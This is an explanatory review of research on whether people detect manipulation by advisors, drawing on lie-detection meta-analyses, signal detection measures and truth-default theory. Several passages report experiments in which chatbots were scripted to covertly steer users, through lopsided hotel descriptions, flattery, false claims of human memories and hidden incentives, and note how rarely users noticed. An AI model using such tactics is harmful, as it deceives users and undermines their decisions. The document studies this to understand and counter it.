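# How well ordinary people detect subtle manipulation by an advisor they rely on

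## What counts as detecting manipulation, and how is it measured?

People take advice from doctors, brokers, colleagues and now chatbots when they have to make a decision they know too little about. Some advisors have an aim they don't disclose. Psychologists have long studied whether the person advised can tell, though most of their work concerns lies, and economists and computer scientists have taken up the question more recently. Here, an advisor is any person or AI system whose recommendations someone uses to make a decision. The person taking the advice is the client, or the user if the advisor is an AI.

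Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that stored patients' records and advised doctors through alerts that prompted them to consider particular treatments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted to a kickback scheme aimed at increasing opioid prescriptions and settled in January 2020. A summary by the law firm Covington, *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), puts the opioid maker's payment at nearly $1 million, in return for an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe the maker's extended-release drugs. The alert did not show doctors who had paid for it. HealthExec reported that drug companies allegedly helped design alerts and sometimes drafted the wording, and that some alerts departed from accepted medical standards.

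Whether a doctor could have detected this depends on what we count as manipulation and which of several quite different things we mean by detecting it.

### Manipulation, persuasion and honest mistakes

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and uses facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation influences the person's decision "by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception, which includes lying, is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is a separate category that forcibly restricts the person's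 options.

Under this definition, manipulation is wrong because of how the advisor influences the client. An advisor who frightens a client into buying a good insurance policy has manipulated the client, even though the purchase did no harm. So a client can't tell from the result whether the advisor manipulated them.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is hidden by definition, and the answer affects how often we should expect people to detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential view, due to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, that manipulation is influence people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On that view, detection rates should be low more or less by definition. The usual objection is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips seem manipulative and are very hard to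 miss. Radim Belohrad proposes a variant in which the manipulator's intentions are what is hidden. This fits advice better, because clients come to an advisor for help with a decision and so already know that the advisor is trying to influence it, but they don't know for what purpose.

In Claudia Mills's account, which the same entry quotes, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" and knows that they are bad. An honest advisor who is wrong may offer the same reasons in the same words, and the client can't see what the advisor knows or who is paying them. Checking the advice doesn't reliably separate the two. A doctor who compared a suspect alert with the medical guidelines might have found that it was poor advice, but an outdated or carelessly written alert would have failed the same comparison. A long run of recommendations would be better evidence, because honest mistakes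 should vary in direction while paid-for ones favor the payer. However, few clients see a long enough run, and an honest advisor with a fixed prejudice would also err consistently in one direction.

It is unclear whether AI systems have intentions that people could detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers an algorithm that tests many versions of an interface and keeps whichever raises purchases or engagement. The algorithm may settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person used them, even though nobody chose them. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's account would count it as manipulating in the full sense, because it influences people without regard to whether it shows them any reasons.

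Experimenters get round this by writing the hidden aim into the AI's instructions, so that they know which conversations are manipulative without having to judge the text. Judging the text is hard. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), two team members labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.35 and 0.49. Cruder tactics are easier to label. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) scripted a chatbot to flatter users or to claim human memories, and two coders looking for these tactics reached a kappa of 0.78. However, both coders confirmed only 40 of the 51 scripted manipulations they checked. So in some cases where an experiment scores a user as missing a manipulation, the chatbot may not have fully carried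 it out.

### Noticing, identifying, resisting, reporting

A doctor who sees an alert that a drug company paid for can do four separate things. She can notice that something is wrong, identify the company's interest behind it, resist by prescribing what she would have prescribed without the alert, and report it to someone able to act.

None of these guarantees the next, and the later ones can happen without the earlier ones. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread resists any manipulation in them without noticing it. Another doctor may feel uneasy about a prompt, be unable to say why, and follow it because patients are waiting. A third may understand exactly how the prompt is manipulative and tell no one.

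The *AI Watchdog* experiment shows that people can resist manipulation more often without reporting it much more often. Its 150 participants planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at ten scripted points. For example, it described Hotel A warmly and Hotel B in a single flat sentence, although Hotel A cost more and had worse Google ratings. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, and the researchers also recorded whether they took the option the chatbot favoured. In total, 120 participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Some participants also had an animated watchdog on the screen, which barked and showed a dismissable warning when it detected a tactic. They took the chatbot's favoured option 53.7% of the time, against 71.7% for people with no watchdog, but flagged only slightly more messages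 (4.3% against 3.7%).

Their ratings afterwards of how much manipulation the conversation had contained were no higher either. The ratings are a useful check because participants may have seen little point in flagging a message that a cartoon dog had just barked at. Flagging rates for individual tactics were also a poor guide to behaviour. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings and memories more than any other tactic, 14% of the time, but still went along with 73% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged flattery 4% of the time and went along with 77% of the suggestions that came with it.

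### Hits, false alarms and the suspicion threshold

Suppose that a person flags half of all manipulative conversations. This sounds respectable until it turns out that she flags half of the honest ones too. Two rates are therefore necessary. The hit rate is the share of manipulative cases that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that she flags. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

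d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The formula assumes that every conversation leaves the client with some amount of unease. For honest conversations, the amounts form a bell curve around a low average, and for manipulative ones they form a second curve of the same width with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. The client flags any conversation whose unease exceeds her suspicion threshold, which the technical literature calls the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, uses d′ for how far apart flawed and sound work look and "criterion" for where the overseer draws the line between them.

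Take two people. A flags 20% of manipulative conversations and 5% of honest ones. B flags 50% and 21%.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 21% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.84 | 0.00 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.64 | −0.81 |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average honest conversation | 1.64 | 0.81 |
| Correct verdicts if half of conversations are manipulative | 57.5% | 64.5% |
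| Correct verdicts if one in twenty is manipulative | 91% | 78% |

A and B are equally good at telling manipulative advisors from honest ones, since their d′ is the same to within rounding. B catches two and a half times as many manipulators as A, but also accuses honest advisors four times as often. A would get B's figures just by becoming more willing to accuse. A d′ of 0.8 is modest. Given one manipulative and one honest conversation side by side, either person would pick out the manipulative one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

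The last two rows show why plain accuracy is a poor substitute. B is more accurate when manipulation is common and A is more accurate when it is rare, although neither has changed. In the bottom row, someone who never suspected manipulation would beat them both, with 95% accuracy.

The distinction changes what researchers conclude from their data. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course on spotting AI-generated pictures that used 50 fake images and only 7 real ones, so the analysts might have learned only to answer "fake" more often. That explanation is unlikely because d′ rose by 0.36 while the threshold hardly moved. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) tested on-screen aids for detecting slanted news. Two of them improved readers' F1 score, which averages the share of biased words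 a reader caught with the share of marked words that were biased, but only one improved d′.

Sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated directly for someone who flags nothing, because z(0%) is minus infinity, and most people in this field flag nothing. The standard correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes for judgments of whether a partner is human, adds half a flag to each count and one case to each total. A user who read the 10 manipulative and 18 neutral messages in *AI Watchdog* and flagged none of them would have a corrected hit rate of 0.5/11 and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/19, which gives a d′ of about 0.25. Small positive values from people who rarely flag therefore deserve little weight.

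### What each way of measuring picks up

Most of the evidence on lies comes from forced judgments. Levine et al. (2021) describe the usual set-up, in which "senders" give true or false messages, "judges" call each one honest or deceptive, and the researchers know the truth. Judges do slightly better than guessing. Because some messages are honest, the design measures false alarms as well as hits, which is a major strength. But it differs from ordinary advice because the judge's only task is to judge, and typically the judge has no decision to make based on the message.

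Levine et al. warn that a study with hundreds of judges but only two or three senders can produce a result peculiar to those senders. Senders differ in how easily people see through them far more than judges differ in skill, with a standard deviation roughly seven times as large. This is also a problem for research on AI, because one chatbot with one set of instructions is close to a single sender, however many people talk to it.

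Asking people for a forced judgment also alerts them that they may have been deceived. Detection is prompted when someone has raised the question of honesty, and unprompted otherwise. A client who is asked "was your advisor being straight with you?" may become suspicious of an innocent remark. In terms of the two bell curves, the question can lower the threshold, which raises both hits and false alarms without changing d′. The hit rate from a prompted study is therefore a bad guide to how often people question their advisor's honesty unprompted.

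Suspicion ratings, which people give on a scale after the conversation, have the same problem and also depend on fallible memory. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 participants (29.5%) who talked to a chatbot with no AI label said afterwards that they had seen one. Nearly all of them knew that they had been talking to an AI, so they may have inferred the label from that. Still, if a similar share of people reported that they "noticed some bias", that would be weak evidence that they noticed anything.

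Flag buttons record suspicion as it happens and tie it to a particular message. They miss people who feel a doubt but don't bother to click, and the button itself mildly prompts suspicion by implying that there may be something to flag. A click also shouldn't be treated as a report, because clicking an icon in an experiment risks nothing and accuses nobody. In *AI Watchdog*, the flagging rate covered only the scripted manipulative messages. Without the flags on neutral messages, we can't tell whether a group that flagged more was more discerning or just readier to click.

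The least leading method is to let people comment freely, without asking about hidden motives, and count who mentions one. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did this with 233 people whose AI agent was neutral, manipulative, or manipulative with a list of psychological tactics to draw on. In financial decisions, 0%, 13.2% and 28.9% of the three groups mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. For emotional problems, the figures were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, a difference that could easily be chance; with about 39 people in each group, 2.5% is one person. These counts are a minimum for noticing, because they miss people who had doubts but didn't write them down. A pointed open question works better for measuring the second step, identifying. Before revealing the answer, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought the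 assistant had been trying to achieve.

Later behaviour matters most to the client, and people can't revise it in hindsight. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus in line with what the AI had argued for. But researchers can't tell from behaviour alone why someone acted. A person who follows the advice may have been tricked or persuaded by a good argument, which is why the DeepMind team call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative". Ignoring the advice is also ambiguous, because the person may have seen through the advisor or not been paying attention. In *AI Watchdog*, half of the people without a watchdog avoided Hotel A, some of them presumably because of the prices. Scoring rules can also make people appear more resistant than they were. At the last manipulation of each task, 54 of 300 choices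 were blank, and the researchers counted every blank as a refusal.

### Why the comparison group decides what a study can show

Any measure of discernment needs honest advisors for comparison. When half of users flag a manipulative chatbot, their discernment (d′) is zero if they would also flag half of honest chatbots, and 1.64 if they would flag one in twenty. Without an honest chatbot in the study, researchers can't tell which is true. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, all 488 participants talked to the same manipulative agent, and about half saw on-screen disclosures of its tactics. Those who saw the disclosures thought the agent less ethical and less reliable, but the same disclosures might have lowered their opinion of an honest assistant just as much.

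Some experiments do include a benign advisor. Sabour and colleagues used a neutral agent, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave its 1,035 participants an assistant with a hidden incentive that was either harmful or served their wellbeing. These experiments still have a problem that goes back to Mills, because the benign advisor is honest and gives good advice, while the manipulative one is dishonest and gives bad advice. Users who react only to bad advice, with no sense of the advisor's motives, would still distinguish the two advisors and produce a fairly high d′. Testing whether people detect manipulation itself would require a third advisor who is honest but mistaken, and none of the AI experiments described here had one.

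## How well do people tell lies from truths when asked to judge?

In lie-detection research, judges hear truths as well as lies, whereas many of the AI experiments include no honest cases for comparison. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents dating from 1941 to 2005, about a third of them unpublished. In these studies, 24,483 judges assessed whether 4,435 people were lying or telling the truth. The review included only studies in which judges worked in real time, without training or a polygraph, and hadn't met the speakers before the study. In a typical study, 41 judges each watched 16 clips with sound, each showing a different speaker and lasting a little under a minute.

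### What 54% accuracy amounts to

Judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Overall accuracy varied little between studies, with the middle half of the samples falling between 50% and 58%. One group of judges reached 73% and another 31%, but results varied most among studies with few judgments, and Bond and DePaulo think random variation is the most likely reason for the occasional high score.

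If we treat a verdict of "lie" as a flag, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate is 39%, the share of truths that judges disbelieved. Sensitivity is then:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 samples and got an average of 0.24, which is very low. A person with a d′ of 0.2 who was shown a lie and a truth side by side would pick out the lie about 56% of the time.

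The paper's abstract gives a larger number, a d of roughly 0.40, which is easy to mistake for d′. Both divide the difference between truths and lies by a measure of spread. For d′, the spread is how much a judge's unease varies from one statement to the next. For d, it is mostly how much judges differ from one another in their overall scores. A score averaged over many statements varies less than a reaction to a single statement, so d comes out larger, and it grows with the length of the test. Suppose equally able judges believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If each hears eight truths and eight lies, chance alone spreads their scores by about 17 percentage points and d is about 0.46. If each hears 32 truths and 32 lies, d doubles to 0.92, even though the judges are no better at catching lies. Bond and DePaulo use d to compare lie detection with other findings in social psychology, where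 it ranks at about the 60th percentile, but d doesn't measure how often a client would be right about an advisor.

Money doesn't seem to make judges much more accurate. Only 12% of the groups had any special incentive to succeed, so the judges may not have tried hard. But *Why Don't People Lie More?* describes an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which students recorded one true and one false video about a news event. The researchers rewarded the students for being believed and the online viewers for guessing correctly, and the viewers still did little better than chance.

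### Why accuracy depends on how common lies are

Judges do better on truths than on lies mainly because they call most statements true (57% on average). Someone guessing at random, but saying "true" at that same rate, would get 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies right. Real judges got 61% and 47%. Their ability therefore added about four points to each figure, and truth bias accounts for the whole 14-point gap between truths and lies.

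Communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this gap the veracity effect, an idea he credits to Hee Sun Park in *Deception and Deception Detection*. It fits Levine's truth-default theory, in which people presume honesty unless something prompts them to doubt it. *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024) also found the effect. Among its Arabic-speaking observers, 79% of those who judged a truthful interview were right, compared with 47% of those who judged a deceptive one.

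In studies where judges caught more lies, they also disbelieved more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mostly in how readily judges called statements lies, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

Park and Levine turned the veracity effect into a formula. Let p be the share of statements that are lies. Judges get 47% of those right, and 61% of the remaining 1 − p, so:

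accuracy = p × 0.47 + (1 − p) × 0.61 = 0.61 − 0.14p

| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy of the average judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% |

The average judge is most accurate where lies are rare, but is no better there at telling lies from truths. The slope of 0.14 is the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, so a judge with no truth bias would have a flat line. As the last column shows, believing everything is more accurate than the average judge whenever lies make up less than about 45% of what people hear, which presumably covers most advice. But accuracy counts every error equally, and someone who believes everything catches no lies.

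Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes tested the model formally in 2006 and found, in the words of their paper's title, that accuracy is "a predictable linear function of message veracity base-rate". In two experiments reported in *The effects of truth–lie base-rates on deception detection accuracy in Korea* (2017), Korean students watched American students deny having cheated on a task, and the judges' accuracy depended on the share of honest denials as the model predicts. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014), by Levine, Clare and colleagues, tested the model in live conversation. In three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, accuracy rose with the share of honest messages (an average correlation of 0.61), whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker.

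Judee Burgoon, a defender of interpersonal deception theory, replied to the 2014 experiments in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015). According to that theory, a person lying in conversation watches for doubt and adjusts, while the listener reacts in turn. Burgoon objects that the Park-Levine model describes the pattern of results without explaining it, that the experiments rest on a mistaken idea of what makes deception interactive, and that people's judgments shift with the deceptiveness of what they hear.

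Her first objection seems right, because if the two rates are fixed, the formula is just arithmetic and couldn't be false. The experiments test whether the rates stay the same when the mix of lies and truths changes, and in the laboratory they roughly do. The objection about shifting judgments matters more for advice. An advisor who notices a client's doubts and changes approach might lower the 47% over the course of a conversation, while a client who asks good follow-up questions might raise it. Bond and DePaulo raise the related worry that liars who can choose where to lie should choose places where people are most trusting. In that case the hit rate would be lowest where lies are most common.

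The 54% average depends partly on how researchers design their experiments. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo pooled, exactly half of the messages were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data from the standpoint of truth-default theory and discusses this convention and its consequences. For readers interested in advisors, the separate rates for truths and lies are more useful than the average, because the average reflects a setting in which half of all statements are lies.

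### Wrong cues or weak cues?

When people in 58 countries were asked how to spot a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was the liar's gaze. But liars make about as much eye contact as anyone else. For years, the standard explanation of poor lie detection was that people look for the wrong signs. The rival explanation is that liars show few visible signs.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested these explanations against each other with the lens model, psychologist Egon Brunswik's method for studying judgments based on uncertain cues. The method measures how strongly each cue correlates with actual lying and with people's judgments of lying. For example, liars give somewhat fewer details (a correlation of −0.20), and judges are more inclined to disbelieve an account with fewer details (−0.37). Judges rely on this cue more than its correlation with lying justifies,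 but they are right to treat fewer details as a sign of lying.

Across 57 cues, those more strongly related to lying also tended to influence judges more strongly, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.72 in 25 sets of speakers for whom a single study had measured both the cues' relation to lying and their relation to judgments. Eye contact, which people say they rely on, was only weakly related to their verdicts (−0.15). Lies are hard to detect because the cues are weak. Their average correlation with lying was 0.09, compared with 0.25 for judgments.

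Apparent competence is one exception. It was among the cues that most strongly made speakers look honest (0.59), yet it had almost no relation to whether they were honest (0.02). The second figure is rough because it comes from only three studies with 90 speakers. Still, an advisor who sounds competent seems to gain credibility that has nothing to do with their honesty.

Hartwig and Bond then split accuracy into three factors. They measure accuracy as the correlation between actual lying and judged lying, which is 0.21:

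0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well a statistical formula predicts lying from several cues together. The 0.63 measures how well a similar formula predicts people's verdicts from cues, so it falls when judges are inconsistent. The 0.93 measures how closely the two formulas agree, and it would be low if people relied on the wrong cues.

Accuracy is low mainly because cues predict lying only weakly, as we can see by improving one factor at a time. Perfect agreement between the formulas would raise accuracy from 0.21 to only 0.23, and perfectly consistent judges would reach 0.33. For comparison, Hartwig and Bond use a review of 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment, in which cues predicted the thing being judged with a correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lies that well, people's present habits would give them an accuracy of 0.47.

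The 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers instead of measuring it. They assumed that what the cues don't explain about lying is unrelated to what they don't explain about the verdicts. If the two are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the figure drops to between 0.73 and 0.86. Choosing better cues would then help people more, but the weakness of the cues would still limit their accuracy most.

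Levine explains people's small success differently. He thinks that a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, and that how honest everyone else seems has nothing to do with whether they are telling the truth. It would take few terrible liars to produce the pooled rates. If 13% of lies were completely transparent and judges disbelieved 39% of the rest, the same rate at which they disbelieve truths, they would detect 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.39, or 47%, of lies, which is what Bond and DePaulo found. Levine's account is compatible with the lens model results, since a cue that is strong in a few speakers and absent in the rest will look weak on average. But this kind of detection would help clients little, because people who lie that badly probably don't last long in a job that depends on misleading customers.

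Some evidence also suggests that people may notice a difference between lies and truths even when they fail to identify which is which. Hartwig and Bond describe a meta-analysis in which judges felt more confident after a truthful statement than after a lie, whichever verdict they gave. In a study of people in close relationships, judges' explicit verdicts were inaccurate, but they reported more suspicion while watching lies.

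A questioner may be able to strengthen weak cues. In a 2005 experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, everyone handled a briefcase and some people stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the case, guilty and innocent people gave equally plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something. When the interviewer didn't mention the fingerprints and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, the thieves often denied having been near it. The interviewer had evidence that the thieves didn't know about. A client who has checked some facts independently before a meeting is in a similar position, but most clients consult an advisor because they don't have such facts.

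### Are some people reliably better?

In nearly every study, a few judges do impressively well. But in a typical study, with 41 judges and 16 statements, about three people would be expected to get at least 12 right by luck even if everyone's true accuracy were 54%. To show that some people are better judges than others, researchers have to show that scores vary more than luck would produce.

In a second meta-analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found, as Hartwig and Bond summarise it, that individuals "barely differ from one another" in the ability to detect deceit. Professionals such as police officers do no better than students when both judge the same statements.

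People do differ in how readily they believe others. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites a large replication in which more trusting people called more statements true but were no more or less accurate. Having the most skeptical person in an office check an advisor would therefore catch more lies but also lead to more false accusations.

### From a stranger on video to a trusted advisor

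Clients often know their advisors, but Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which judge and speaker had met beforehand. Their closest evidence is 21 experimental comparisons in which some judges had already seen or heard the speaker. Those judges were right 55.9% of the time, a small but real gain over the 52.3% for other judges. But familiarity also made people more trusting. After adjustment for other differences between studies, judges called 62% of messages from familiar speakers true, against 55% for unfamiliar ones. People who talked with the speaker themselves called 65% of messages true, about ten points more than people who watched the speaker talk to somebody else, and controlled experiments found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Bond and DePaulo also report that even long-term acquaintances score within a few points of 50%. So low sensitivity probably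 carries over to a trusted advisor, and people may catch fewer than 47% of that advisor's lies.

The results from short clips apply less well to advisors people rely on for years. The judges had to decide on the spot and couldn't look anything up. Outside the laboratory, according to Levine, most lies come to light afterwards, through a confession or evidence that the statement was false. Bond and DePaulo describe discoveries that took weeks or months and often involved third parties. A client who takes advice for years gets some of this evidence, for example when a fund fails to grow or a treatment doesn't work. The experiments therefore probably understate how many lies clients eventually discover, but they may be a fair guide to how many clients discover before acting on the advice, such as by signing a mortgage.

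Judges in these experiments also didn't know what the speaker stood to gain. People use such knowledge in ordinary life, as when jurors discount an expert's testimony after learning that the expert received a fee. Bond and DePaulo suspect that their figure for truth bias understates how much people believe others in daily life, where they don't have to give a verdict.

Chatbot users can't see or hear their advisor, but this seems to matter little for detecting lies. Judges who saw silent video were right only 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges who read transcripts did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who had both picture and sound. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 246 people judged true and false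 autobiographical statements as audio, transcripts or video with sound. Bogaard and colleagues expected the format to matter but found no significant difference. However, the liars in these transcripts had to invent a story and keep it consistent. A language model can write detailed and confident prose whether or not the content is true, so its text may lack even the faint cues found in human speech.

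Lie-detection findings are hardest to apply to selective truths. The experiments generally ask speakers to say something false, and the more useful cues, fewer details and slightly lower plausibility, come from the strain of making things up. A broker who describes a fund's three good years and leaves out the seven bad ones has invented nothing, and can give as much detail as the client likes. Researchers have started to study such omissions directly. *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies* (2026) examines how verbal cues depend on how much a speaker leaves out and how important the missing part is. People probably detect a smaller share of these omissions than the 47% of outright lies they detect. Asking them to judge whether a statement is true or false, as experiments usually do, wouldn't help, because the broker's statement is true.

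## How often do people become suspicious unprompted?

The judges who caught 47% of lies were looking for them because a researcher had asked them to. A client listening to a broker usually gets no such prompt and may never consider whether the broker is honest. Lie-detection researchers were slow to study whether people become suspicious unprompted, because they usually ask every judge for a verdict and so assume that judges would have formed one anyway.

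### Counting thoughts about honesty

*Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) describes two earlier experiments on whether people think about honesty without being asked, the first run with Timothy Levine. In the first, 72 people watched taped interviews of speakers talking about their own lives and wrote down whatever they were thinking, some before answering the usual question about the speaker's honesty and others after. Viewers who hadn't yet seen the question mentioned honesty for 4.23% of messages, where a message is one question and its answer. Viewers who had seen it mentioned honesty for 23.93%. In the second experiment, 68 people interviewed someone face to face and reported their thoughts aloud. The rates were lower, at under 1% before the question and 8.46% after it. Later papers usually cite Clare and Levine's 2019 article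 *Documenting the truth default* for the finding that people seldom assess honesty unprompted.

Each interview had 16 messages, so a rate of 4.23% means about two mentions of honesty for every three viewers. This per-message rate can't be compared directly with the share of people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment who remarked on an AI agent's motives at some point. The 4.23% figure overstates suspicion because the coders counted expressions of belief as well as doubt. But it could also miss some suspicion, because people don't write down every passing thought, and someone speaking aloud may hold back an accusation.

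Combining these figures with the earlier ones gives a rough estimate of how many lies people catch unprompted. If listeners consider whether the speaker is being honest for 4.23% of lies, and then catch those lies at the prompted rate of 47%, they would catch about 2% of all lies. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since a clumsy lie should attract more thought than an average message. But the estimate fits the claim in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary on truth-default theory, that real-time accuracy on lies "approaches zero" when nothing brings deception to mind.

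In Clare's third experiment, 186 students watched a ten-minute job interview. Among those who listed their thoughts first, students who had not been warned about deception wrote an average of 0.42 thoughts about honesty. Those who were told that the applicant might be somewhat deceptive, and that they should try to tell if she was lying, wrote 0.79. Students across the experiment listed an average of about seven relevant thoughts, so even those told to look for lying gave most of their attention to other things.

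On a questionnaire, however, students who had not been warned rated how much they had considered the applicant's honesty at an average of 5.26 on a seven-point scale, well above the midpoint. Their ratings correlated only 0.33 with the number of thoughts about honesty that they wrote down. Clare wonders whether the students were considering honesty throughout, since the applicant obviously wanted the job, but points out that few of them wrote anything about it. More likely, people who are asked about their suspicions afterwards remember having more of them than they did.

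### Belief as the default

Levine explains these low rates with truth-default theory, in which listeners start by taking a message as true without deciding to. According to *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, it doesn't even occur to people in ordinary conversation that they might doubt the speaker. That goes further than truth bias, which also covers people who consider whether a statement is a lie and decide to believe it.

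The second step is a trigger. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, list the main ones:

- the speaker has an apparent motive to lie
- the speaker behaves in a way that people associate with lying
- the message contradicts itself, or something the listener knows
- a third party supplies contrary information.

A strong enough trigger makes the listener examine the message. The listener then concludes that it is a lie only if the evidence is also strong enough, and otherwise goes on believing it. The trigger may come long after the lie.

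A client has one threshold for considering that an advisor might be dishonest and another for concluding that the advisor is. Experiments that ask participants to judge honesty prompt all of them to consider dishonesty, so they measure the second threshold. People tend to believe others even when prompted this way. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, with Steve McCornack in 1990, participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious were still biased toward judging messages as truthful.

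Triggers don't always make people suspicious. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes an experiment with three written statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who had no further information judged all three truthful. Information about a motive to lie made people less inclined to believe the statements, except those of high quality, which they still believed. Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore found that even extreme implausibility doesn't always overcome people's tendency to believe. According to Levine, hearing someone else question a speaker makes people more likely to believe the speaker's answer and doesn't improve their accuracy.

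Clare found no clear sign that people become more suspicious when the outcome affects them. Students who thought the applicant would join a board with influence over their own lives wrote an average of 0.81 thoughts about honesty, compared with 0.72 for students who thought she wanted a research assistant's job. This was a weak test, because the first group rated the outcome's importance to them at only 4.03 out of 7.

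A manipulative advisor has good reason to hide anything that might trigger suspicion. Practice Fusion's alerts did not disclose that an opioid maker had paid for them, which removed the most obvious trigger. Because the alerts came from software, doctors also could not judge the advisor's manner. A doctor could still have noticed that an alert conflicted with medical guidelines, but only if she knew the guidelines well or had a reason to look them up.

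### The adaptive account

*ALIED* (Street, 2015), short for "adaptive lie detector", offers a rival explanation. It proposes that people don't believe by default but use both information about the particular statement and more general beliefs, such as that Mark rarely lies or that salespeople often do. If Mark says he has never been to France, a photograph of him beside the Eiffel Tower is information about that particular statement. The weaker such information is, the more people rely on their general beliefs. Since most people are honest most of the time and liars show few signs, the best guess is usually that a statement is true, which makes truth bias sensible. Where people expect lies, the same process should produce a bias toward disbelief.

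In *Lie–truth judgments* (2024), Levine and Street compare their theories and agree that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour. They disagree about the process: Street thinks people judge a statement true or false in the same way, while Levine thinks people need a trigger to judge it false. Counting how often people believe what they hear can't settle this disagreement.

A better test would use a setting where people expect most speakers to lie and the signs of lying are weak. Street predicts that people there will disbelieve as quickly and easily as they believe elsewhere, and that their accuracy will rise with the share of lies. In Bond and DePaulo's pooled results, judges correctly identify 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If expecting lies swapped those rates, and 90% of statements were lies, accuracy would be 59.6%, compared with 48.4% for judges with the ordinary truth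 bias.

Some evidence favours Street. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, lean toward disbelief. Street cites experiments in which people judged statements to be lies as quickly as they judged them to be true. When judges can answer "unsure", truth bias shrinks or disappears, which suggests that many verdicts of "true" are guesses. In the first three experiments of *The Source of the Truth Bias*, the decline in bias did not depend on how much time judges had to think. A fourth experiment suggested that judges believed statements that seemed internally consistent.

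Levine's theory also draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who followed Spinoza in holding that people can't understand a statement without at first believing it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) tested this by having people read statements and then identify words that the statements implied. People identified the words faster if they knew the statement was true than if they knew it was false or didn't know either way. If understanding always involved belief, a statement of unknown truth should have had the same effect as a true one. The result counts against Gilbert's claim, but Levine's theory requires only the weaker claim that doubt seldom arises unprompted.

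Most of the evidence for Street's account comes from people whom researchers had asked for a verdict or made wary, while Levine's central claim is about people who have had neither prompt. Levine could also count a general expectation of lies as a trigger. Street objects, with some justification, that an open-ended list of triggers makes Levine's theory very hard to refute. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to show that what unprompted listeners know about a setting affects how they take in a message before anything in it seems odd. Clare's thought lists can't show this, because people might weigh such knowledge too quickly to have anything to write down.

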